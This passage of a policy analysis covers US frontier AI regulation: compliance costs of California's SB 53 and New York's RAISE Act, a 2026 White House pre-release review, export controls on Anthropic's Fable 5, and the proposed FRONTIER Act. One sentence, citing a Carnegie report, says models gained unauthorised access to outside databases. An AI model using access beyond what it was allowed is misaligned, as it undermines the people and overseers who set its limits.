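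If SB 53 is cheap to comply with, that is partly because it requires so little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their promises, and must rely on reporters, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough." SB 53's low cost is therefore not evidence that the additional checking critics want would also be cheap.

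Policymakers have so far learned more about risk than about cost. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, reviews the year since SB 53 passed. It says that models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and that New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. The report's summary gives no figure for what developers spent.

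The cost of complying with SB 53 isn't settled. Ziosi and colleagues list choices that California still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The same statute could lead to a ten-page framework or a three-hundred-page one, and the longer one would take much more staff time. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes.

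### A year's compliance, worked through

The table estimates compliance costs for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, spends all of it and releases one new frontier model each year. It assumes the developer starts with no safety programme and must do everything that either state has required, including the audit New York originally required. Euro figures are converted at $1.15 per euro.

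| Work | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and records | $0.4 million | The Future Society's figure for documentation and quality management |
| Internal and outside testing | $1.2 million | The Future Society's figures for a model at 10^26 operations |
| Reports to the state | $0.15 million | 1,000 hours at $150 |
| Audit, including staff time | $0.4 million | Assumption |
| Total | $2.15 million | |

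The total is 0.43 per cent of the developer's spending. If the developer already tests its models and has a safety framework, the laws add only the reports and the audit, which cost $550,000, or 0.11 per cent of its spending.

A laboratory with 30 staff that trained a model at the same threshold would spend $139 million on computing and $15 million on people. If it had to do all the same work, compliance would cost 1.4 per cent of its budget, more than three times the larger developer's share. The expense probably wouldn't stop it. Staff time would be harder to find, since testing would occupy five people, a sixth of the laboratory, for more than five months. It could hire more people, but the few who know how to test for dangerous capabilities mostly work for its competitors.

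Neither state's law applies to a 30-person laboratory that trains smaller models and spends $20 million a year, because it can't afford a run of 10^26 operations at these prices. If it had to meet the full duties, compliance would take about 11 per cent of its budget. That would be a real barrier to entry, and startup groups are right to fear any law that would impose those duties on a company like this.

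The richer laboratory is also exempt from most of the compliance work if its revenue is below $500 million. In California, its main routine duty is to publish a transparency report. At 100 hours and $150 an hour, the report costs $15,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the laboratory's budget.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. If everything cost ten times as much, the shares would be 4.3 per cent for the large developer and 14 per cent for the fully covered laboratory. At 14 per cent, compliance costs could keep a laboratory with thin margins from starting. The conclusion that the revenue threshold protects startups doesn't depend on the most optimistic estimates, but without the threshold, the effect on startups would depend on how accurate the estimates are.

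Complying with a second state's law adds much less cost than complying with the first if the second state accepts the same documents. The developer can then reuse its California tests for New York. If it only has to file its reports twice, New York's law adds $150,000 in the example. The cost rises if the states require different tests or define incidents differently, and New York's new office has the power to write rules that could create such differences.

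### Would startups that use these models pay more?

Engine argues, as it did with SB 1047, that startups could end up paying for requirements placed on the developers whose models they use. It worries more about mandatory outside audits and liability for what users do, which it expects to reduce the supply of models, especially open ones.

SB 53 would raise prices only slightly on any reasonable assumption. If the developer in the example passed its full $2.15 million on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.43 per cent. A startup that pays $5,000 a month for access to the model would pay $21.50 more. If compliance cost ten times as much, the startup would pay an extra $215 a month, which a company with a monthly budget of $55,000 would notice but survive. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would need to raise prices by only about 0.01 per cent, and competition from uncovered developers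 limits what any covered developer can charge.

A more serious possibility is that startups would have to wait longer for new models. Neither law lets an official hold a model back, but a developer might delay a release if it began five months of tests only after training ended. Developers have a strong reason to start earlier, and the large ones test their models before release anyway. The legislature's version of RAISE could have kept a model off the market if its developer found an unreasonable risk, and startups planning to use that model would have needed another.

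The indirect harm that startups feared most from SB 1047 was the loss of new open models. That loss is much less likely under SB 53 and the RAISE Act because open-weight developers can meet both laws' publishing duties. The risk would return if a state made developers liable for modified copies of their models.

The laws may also have smaller effects on customers. In its alert on SB 53, McGuireWoods considered businesses that use AI for underwriting, credit decisions and fraud detection, although the law is aimed primarily at large developers. A bank that reads its supplier's new safety documents may start asking startups for similar ones. No law would require a startup to provide them, but it might lose the contract if it didn't. On the other hand, a startup choosing between two models can now read published risk assessments that it could not have afforded to produce.

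### The campaign against RAISE

Opponents spent heavily arguing that RAISE would hurt startups. New York venture capitalists had already written to legislative leaders on 29 May 2025, according to Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). In a memo quoted by City & State New York, the American Innovators Network supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" but said the bills before the legislature went far beyond that.

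By October the coalition had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year, Transformer found. It had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. One included "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting local people, running petitions and organising on social media. The coalition had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising, including almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against RAISE that appeared more than 6 million times. Facebook advertisements offered viewers a form letter to send to the governor.

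Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, told Transformer that he saw the spending as an attempt by groups which had "lost the substantive debate" to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money", and compared them to tobacco and oil companies. He said that he had sent drafts to the leading AI companies well before introducing the bill and that some had engaged seriously, but that Californian venture capital groups had declined to propose specific changes. Senator Wiener had made almost the same complaint about Y Combinator and a16z in 2024.

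The coalition did not respond to Transformer's requests for comment, but its campaign page had answered the general charge. It claimed that many AI companies support "smart, targeted regulation" and oppose only rules that burden startups and entrench the largest firms. a16z defends its lobbying by saying that startups would otherwise go unrepresented. Both answers are less convincing because the campaign described the bill's coverage inaccurately.

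Hochul's amendments gave the coalition part of what it wanted. The campaign may not have caused them, because California had just passed a law with a revenue threshold and New York had its own reasons to match it. Well-funded laboratories with little revenue gained the most from the change, since ordinary startups already fell below the earlier $100 million threshold.

Nationally, a16z has backed Leading the Future, a super PAC it helped launch, whose $100 million is far more than the coalition spent in Albany. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, describes the super PAC as part of a wider effort to keep rules weak. He also points to former partners in government posts and the firm's push for an executive order against state AI laws. He concludes that the lax regulation a16z favours would increase its profits. The firm did not respond to his request for comment.

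Johnston's evidence is a survey of 18 investments, which he chose because they were notorious. One is Doublespeed, which received $1 million through a16z's Speedrun programme. It runs thousands of phones with fake social media accounts that post AI-generated advertising as though real people had made it. Companies like this have good reason to fear rules on deception and consumer protection. But SB 53 and RAISE wouldn't apply to a company that runs a phone farm, so the investments explain a16z's general interest in weak AI regulation better than its opposition to frontier laws. The financial motive is a reason to check the cost figures, which for these two laws either don't exist or measure something else.

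After the November 2026 midterms, Democrats had majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. These totals are a poor measure of what a super PAC achieved, since it spends on particular candidates. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two issues, so a voter angry about a data centre's electricity demand would count the same as one worried about dangerous models.

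The state results may matter more to startups. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Many of their candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. If the new laws copy SB 53, they will add little to a startup's costs. Rules on privacy or automated decisions could add much more, because they apply to the companies that Engine and the American Innovators Network say they defend.

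## The White House's pre-release review of 2026

California and New York let developers release frontier models without prior approval. In 2026 the Trump administration began deciding when some developers could release theirs, although Congress had passed no law authorizing it to do so. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had backed Trump in 2024, in part because he promised to lift restrictions on AI.

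### From a request to an executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of security flaws unknown to the makers of major operating systems and web browsers. The company first gave it to selected partners so they could fix their software. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to widen that access, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to fear that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. They also had a concern unrelated to safety, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

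No law gave the White House power to block the model, and Transformer pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. But the company was already in trouble with the government. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

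On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. None of the five participating companies was small. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the testers versions with safeguards weakened or removed. The announcement did not give CAISI the power to stop a release.

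Some officials wanted to go further. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering requiring models to be "proven safe" before release, like a new drug, as quoted in Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. The administration backed away from his remark. In May, Trump pulled a draft executive order after technology executives had already gathered at the White House to watch him sign it, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that this draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, and that an even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory.

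### How the order works

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary pre-release review.

1. Officials measure how good a model is at cyberattacks, using a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes it a "covered frontier model".
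2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it. Suppose Larch, the imaginary company with a very large model and little revenue, wants a public release on 1 March and the partners need 45 days. The partners would have to get the model on 15 January, and the government on 16 December.

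That adds two and a half months. The startup in the earlier model of market entry spends $2 million a month, so the wait would cost it $5 million. After also paying the $5 million compliance cost, it would have $5 million left, so a review that kept to this timetable would not have deterred it.

The benchmark does not depend on computing power, training cost or revenue, so small companies are not exempt. Latham & Watkins expected the order to cover few models beyond those that the state laws already define as frontier models. But a cheap model that a startup trained just to find software flaws might score above the threshold, and because the benchmark is classified, the startup might have to ask the government whether it did.

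The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so if officials kept Larch's model for 60 days, Larch could not sue them for breaking the order.

### Three weeks without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5, a commercial version of Mythos, on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a Commerce Department directive to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the only way to be sure of complying was to switch both models off for everyone.

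The department used its power over exports. It can privately tell a company that a product now needs an export licence, as Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, explained in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Giving a foreigner access inside the United States can count as an export too. The Biden administration had mostly avoided applying that rule to new technologies because of the effect on American businesses. The government therefore imposed a literal licence requirement on these two models, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming one.

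Anthropic said the letter gave no details. It said officials had described a way around Fable's safeguards only verbally, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws, and that holding every developer to this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A senior administration official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the government didn't publish its evidence.

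Addington (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* that the administration lifted the controls on 30 June and that public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then the government had also delayed OpenAI's broad release of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI launched the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

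Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including whether developers who took part could still share models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

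### Whether this was licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner had already made the fullest case that the review amounted to licensing. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it could hardly treat the government's request as optional.

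Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but people on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Even before the government used export controls, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, had noted that the disclaimer ruled out an FDA for AI but that the same section created much of what a workable mandatory system would need. The centre approved of that direction and thought the order should have gone further.

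The order's text supports the case that the review is voluntary, since it sets no penalty for a developer that stays out. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed a licence without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. The letter to Anthropic also relied on export law, not on the order, and the framework didn't exist yet. Anthropic wasn't avoiding tests either, since it says the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

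In practice, a developer that expects to lose weeks of sales while it waits for a judge has good reason to agree to a request it could legally refuse. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take, and Anthropic got them lifted by negotiating.

A company with a licence knows it may sell its product unless someone revokes the licence. Anthropic had taken part in the government's tests but got no such protection, which makes the review look less like licensing, though in a way that doesn't help developers.

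The government therefore required an actual licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 went through something very close to pre-approval. It's too early to say whether the August framework amounts to either, because that depends on what happens to a developer that declines to take part. There are no public reports of a developer declining.

### The objection from official discretion

The White House's pre-release review in the summer of 2026 gave opponents of licensing a better example of arbitrary official power than any of the bills had, and it also pushed several of them towards asking for a statute.

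Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had argued in the spring against an FDA for AI. They cited propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after Europeans could buy it. The agency took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. After the Fable letter, they wrote *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* in Out of Control. They said the government had behaved as though the FDA had suddenly told everyone to stop drinking milk, without explanation. They argued that developers would hold back new models, since all software has flaws and nobody knew which flaw would bring the next letter. They compared this threat to a "Sword of Damocles" and asked Congress for clear standards and open procedures.

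Chilson and Thierer also suspected that the episode might suit Anthropic, which had called for governments to be able to block dangerous models. In its statement, the company repeated that it wanted governments to have that power, within a fair and transparent statutory process. But it had just lost its best product for 18 days, so it's hard to believe that it wanted the episode.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the review with the FDA. He dislikes the FDA's approach and thinks an AI version would invite capture and political punishment. Yet *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the review "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than the FDA. The FDA has to tie its decisions to specific risks, and Congress oversees it. Even under a strict vetting law, officials would have to publish their reasons and hear appeals,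 whereas Anthropic had only private talks.

Londoño makes the FDA sound more predictable than Stern's device makers found it, but Stern's finding that published criteria shortened the reviews supports his main point. Ball described the problem of unclear demands in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. He imagined a government that bans a drug over one side effect without making clear whether it wants the company to cure that side effect, cure all of them or apologize.

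The other part of the objection is favouritism. Under the present system, Conner writes, a president could secretly make one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and exclude the other's, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. Those examples are hypothetical. In the actual cases, the public lost all access to two models from Anthropic, which was fighting the administration in court, while OpenAI kept a limited launch and got approval within 12 days.

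That is consistent with favouritism, but there is also an innocent explanation. OpenAI had shown the government its plans before the launch, and officials may find it easier to limit a new release than to deal with a flaw in a model already on sale. If the government had published its reasons for both decisions, outsiders could judge between these explanations.

Secrecy can also do more harm to a small company than a stricter public rule would. Suppose a published law makes every developer wait two months, while an unwritten review clears four out of five models immediately and holds the fifth for eight months. The average wait under the review is only 1.6 months, so a large developer with other products to sell might well prefer it. A startup with $10 million left that spends $2 million a month would survive the two-month wait, but under the review it would have a one-in-five chance of running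 out of money after five months. Nobody could tell investors when the wait would end, though they might lend the startup more if they knew.

### Who lost time and who had access

The companies that the government is known to have held up were two of the largest AI developers in the world.

| Model | What the government did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos (Anthropic) | Asked the company not to widen access | Not clear |
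| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Required a licence, after which the company switched them off | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Asked for a launch to selected partners only | 12 days |

The published accounts do not name a startup or an open-weight release that the review delayed. This counts against the simple version of the entrenchment argument, in which incumbents get permission and small companies don't. But it is not strong evidence that small developers were unaffected, because a startup that quietly postponed a model after a call from an official would not show up in the news.

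Everyone who had built on Fable in its first three days, including startups, suddenly lost a model they were renting, as Andreessen Horowitz had feared would happen under SB 1047. Their losses were limited because Anthropic's other models stayed online.

Quinn Slack, who runs the AI-agent startup Amp, told a rally of about 50 technology workers that the government had set "a dangerous precedent", according to Mint's *The Anthropic Fable ban is over*. The outage also supported the case for open weights, since a startup running its own copy of a model would have kept working.

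A similar directive would be much harder on a small developer than it was on Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality, and a system for doing so costs a small company nearly as much to build as a large one. If eight of Larch's 20 engineers were foreign, they could no longer work on its only model. An open-weight developer couldn't comply once it had published its model, because it can't check who already has a copy. It would have to get the government's agreement before publishing or risk a directive it couldn't follow.

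Three large companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also commented on the draft framework for the review before it was final, according to an Axios report relayed by tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian news story. A White House official said the administration was working with many more companies, but officials would give the criteria only to developers and researchers who needed them. The worry about Fable also seems to have reached the government through a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, according to ChinaTalk. The founder of a small company would have trouble reaching officials that way.

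Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the White House briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. A startup would want to know how the government would protect its model and how long the review would take. Startups also couldn't contest an unpublished framework the way they contested SB 1047 in California, where they read the bill, attacked its clauses and won several amendments.

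A startup close to the frontier would probably be better off under a statute with a published threshold, a deadline and a right of appeal than under the White House's review. Other statutes might be no better for it, such as S. 2938, which has no deadline for its tests and would fine a small developer at least $1 million a day. A startup far below the frontier has little to fear as a developer from either kind of regime, though it could still lose access to a model it rents.

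### What a16z said about it

On 29 June, the day before the government lifted the controls, Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) that Andreessen and Horowitz had never cared mainly about policy and had backed Trump for access and power. He cited their own July 2024 podcast, in which they complained that they had tried and failed to meet President Biden, and Andreessen described a three-hour dinner with Trump. They also said they had confirmed Trump's AI policy with him in person.

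The podcast shows that access mattered to them, but they also objected to what Biden was doing on AI and cryptocurrency, so it doesn't show that policy was a pretext. Horowitz also said that when things started happening that needed regulation, "then we should regulate them". Someone who holds that view could consistently support a review of Mythos, which had already found thousands of real security flaws.

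The review is harder to reconcile with what the firm says about licensing. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, an undated podcast apparently from before the June order, Matt Perault discussed a rule requiring models to reach a certain score on a government benchmark before release. "We hear that as licensing," he said. He worried that a few companies would shape a single official benchmark to suit themselves, and preferred to let developers choose among many. He also objected to voluntary schemes that reward companies for taking part, because startups that can't afford the process miss the reward. By Perault's standard, the review is worse than the schemes he was criticising, because the order relies on one classified benchmark and, after the Fable letter, developers had reason to fear punishment as well as hope for a reward.

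On the same podcast, Collin McCune said the president "deserves a lot of credit for leadership" on AI and praised several of his advisers, one of them a former colleague at the firm. McCune and Perault were discussing the administration's proposals to Congress, which contained few rules on developing models, so their praise doesn't amount to approval of the later review.

The firm had fought SB 1047 publicly and in detail, but it doesn't appear to have published anything comparable about the executive order or the Fable letter, even though the government had done more to Anthropic in one afternoon than SB 1047 would have let California do without going to court. Horowitz spoke publicly in July, but about proposals to restrict open models. Masnick's suspicion therefore has some support, although the founders may have objected in private, where they would have had a good chance of being heard,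 unlike a startup without friends in the White House.

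## The FRONTIER Act and the proposals to let government block a release

The export order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 led even some opponents of licensing to ask Congress for clear rules on when officials may stop a model. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill with such rules, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would let developers release a model without a licence or approval. It would, however, require licences for the private firms that assess the largest developers, and allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model in an emergency.

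The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that the two released in June. That draft required a licensed assessor for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but the July bill has three tiers and requires an assessor only for developers in the top one. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, as saying the bill focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and left startups alone. Startups do avoid the expensive duties, but they can still fall into the lowest tier.

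### Three tiers of developer

Each tier adds to the duties of the one below it. The money thresholds are totals for the past 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new or substantially changed model; reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
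| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed organization |

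A large developer may not build or run a frontier model without registering, and the fine for doing so is $10,000 a day. To register, the company only has to file a statement about its owners and contacts and pay a fee. Unlike a licensing authority, officials have no grounds under the bill for turning down a complete statement.

The next table applies the tiers to four developers. The first three are invented.

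| Developer | AI spending over 36 months | Revenue over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with 30 staff | $462 million | $20 million | Lowest |
| Open-weight developer | $1.5 billion | $30 million | Lowest |
| Growing company | $1.05 billion | $60 million | Middle |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Above $10 billion | Above $5 billion | Top |

The laboratory has few obligations beyond those it would have under SB 53, where the yearly report might cost it $15,000. It would have no obligations if it trained each of its models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

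The open-weight developer spends enough for the middle tier but earns too little. It has to publish a report when it releases the weights. The bill counts that release as a substantial change if the model was previously available only as a hosted service. The developer doesn't have to monitor or recall copies, and it has to report incidents only when it learns of them.

Daniel Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, was pleased that the lowest tier has no revenue threshold. The June draft had exempted rich laboratories with no revenue, and in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Parshall (2026) expected the change to reveal what one of them, Safe Superintelligence, had been doing. That is optimistic, because a developer must issue the public report only when it makes a model available to outsiders. A laboratory that releases nothing would only have to report incidents, and those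 reports are confidential.

The growing company has the most new work. Under the assumptions used earlier for the state laws, a full safety programme would cost it about $2.15 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of its AI spending. Once the law is fully in force, the company has 90 days after crossing the threshold to publish its framework and hire an auditor. It would be wise to start earlier, and it can do so because it knows its own spending and can predict when it will cross the threshold.

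The bill doesn't make fully clear whether a startup that modifies another company's model counts as a frontier developer. It counts the computing used for the original training together with any later fine-tuning, so a health startup that spent $5,000 altering a very large open model might seem to qualify. The startup could answer that it didn't do the original training. S. 2938 leaves the same doubt but sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. Under this bill that amount is the maximum, and a judge could impose far less.

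### The licensed assessors

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private, government-licensed assessor that judges whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The nonprofit Fathom (2026) has promoted the idea for years and wants a competitive market of IVOs. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom compared verification to an independent crash test and said that the state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework".

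For OpenAI, an assessment would work as follows.

1. OpenAI hires an IVO and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
2. At least every six months, the IVO reports to OpenAI and the Commerce Department at the same time, listing any weaknesses and how to fix them.
3. OpenAI has 14 days to say what it will do, and the IVO has seven more to say whether that is enough.
4. OpenAI publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

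The IVO has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits but might cause a $100 billion disaster. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes, but if it is one in ten, the loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure such a chance precisely, so two competent assessors could easily disagree.

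A bad report does not stop a release. The bill fines developers for denying access or failing to report, but not for having inadequate safeguards. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides what to do. Fathom wants government to have the power to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. That power might prevent some disasters, but it would also bring the bill much closer to pre-approval.

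Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes the scheme because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Its weakness is that much then depends on who the assessors are. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, yet it would have only about five potential customers, by Parshall's count of the top tier. An IVO with two clients would lose half its income if either left. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues from the history of financial auditing that oversight comes too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

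### How the Secretary could stop a model

The emergency power applies to every frontier developer, including the smallest. For example, the Secretary could decide that Larch, the imaginary company with a very large model and $40 million in annual revenue, has to switch its model off.

- On 1 March the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The Secretary must first warn Larch and let it fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
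- On 3 March Larch asks for a hearing, well within its limit of 10 days.
- By 2 April the Secretary must decide the matter, after showing Larch the evidence and justifying the order.
- On 8 April the Secretary issues a final order, just before the provisional one runs out. Larch can now sue in the federal court in Washington, D.C.
- On 7 July the final order expires, unless the Secretary renews it on the basis of a new finding.

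So more than five weeks would pass before a judge considered the order, unless Larch claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. In either case, the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. By 7 July the model would have been off for 128 days. A startup that spends $2 million a month would have spent about $8.4 million in that time, so one with $10 million in the bank would survive the first final order but not a renewal.

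Anthropic would have known more under this procedure than it did in June, because the order would have had to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting it. But the company might not have got Fable 5 back any sooner, since the export controls lasted 18 days and the Secretary can take 30 days to decide after a hearing request.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to stop an action that bypassed the procedure. This clause answers much of the complaint about de facto licensing, but officials could still restrict a model for another stated reason, such as keeping it from foreign spies. The government never published its reasons in the Fable case, so it's unclear whether the clause would have prevented that order.

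Two other parts of the procedure would worry a small developer. The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Since a catastrophic risk is itself only a material chance of harm, an official could argue that a present chance of a disaster several years away is enough. A court might well reject that reading, but Larch would have been closed for weeks by then. The Secretary must also carry out a technical assessment before making the finding behind a final order, but only if the department has already published methods for one. An administration that publishes no methods can skip the assessment, and developers are left to guess what evidence it wants.

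Parshall points out that the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would run the system, needs no Senate confirmation and gets no budget in the bill. The Secretary must consult this official about emergency orders but can ignore the advice.

### Other proposals to block a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Department, which would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most advanced systems would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. As with SB 1047, an open-weight developer could meet this requirement only if it were limited to copies the developer controls. Congress couldn't sensibly pass both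 bills unchanged, because the FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure exclusive.

Ted Cruz was negotiating a separate bill in the Senate, and Reuters reported on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models. Those talks had stalled by late September without an agreed text, so the clearest comparison is with bills and actions whose terms are known.

| | Who decides | On what standard | How the developer can object |
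|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | A court, if the state attorney general sues | Whether the developer took reasonable care | Defends itself in court, then appeals |
| S. 2938 | Nobody formally; the developer must take part in federal tests | None | No special procedure |
| The order on Fable 5 | The Commerce Department | Not published | Private talks or a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing, then a federal court |

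Requiring a court to decide first gives a startup the most protection against a hasty or hostile official, but a dangerous model may stay available while the judge learns about it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first, which risks wrongly blocking a model. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days. Quick review would help small developers more than large ones because they have less money to get through a delay.

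Each of these measures could stop a model after officials have found a reason to. None requires every developer to wait for permission, although S. 2938 might have that effect in practice. In the earlier model of market entry, the requirement to wait for permission kept the startup out.

### What is left of the entrenchment argument

The FRONTIER Act exempts nearly all startups from its expensive duties, so it's hard to argue that compliance costs would keep them out of the market. The remaining arguments concern the supply of assessors, changes to the thresholds, and startups that rent a covered model.

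Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them work for the developers. Suppose each of the five largest developers needs 20 full-time specialists from an IVO, and scarcity raises the cost of a specialist from $500,000 a year to $2 million. Each developer would pay $40 million a year instead of $10 million, which is 1.2 per cent of average yearly spending for a company at the $10 billion threshold.

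The growing company in the middle tier doesn't need an IVO. But its yearly auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, so the auditor would compete with IVOs for the same staff. If the audit took one specialist a full year, its cost would rise from $500,000 to $2 million, or about 0.6 per cent of the company's AI spending. These price increases are large, but they wouldn't keep either company out of the market.

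A company that couldn't hire an IVO would have a more serious problem. Under the bill, the time limit for the first assessments starts only once a licensed IVO has room for a client. But a company that enters the top tier later has 90 days to retain one, even if all the IVOs are full. If it failed, the maximum fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million a year, about 11 per cent of average spending at the threshold. Prosecutors might not pursue a company that had honestly tried, but investors would prefer not to rely on that.

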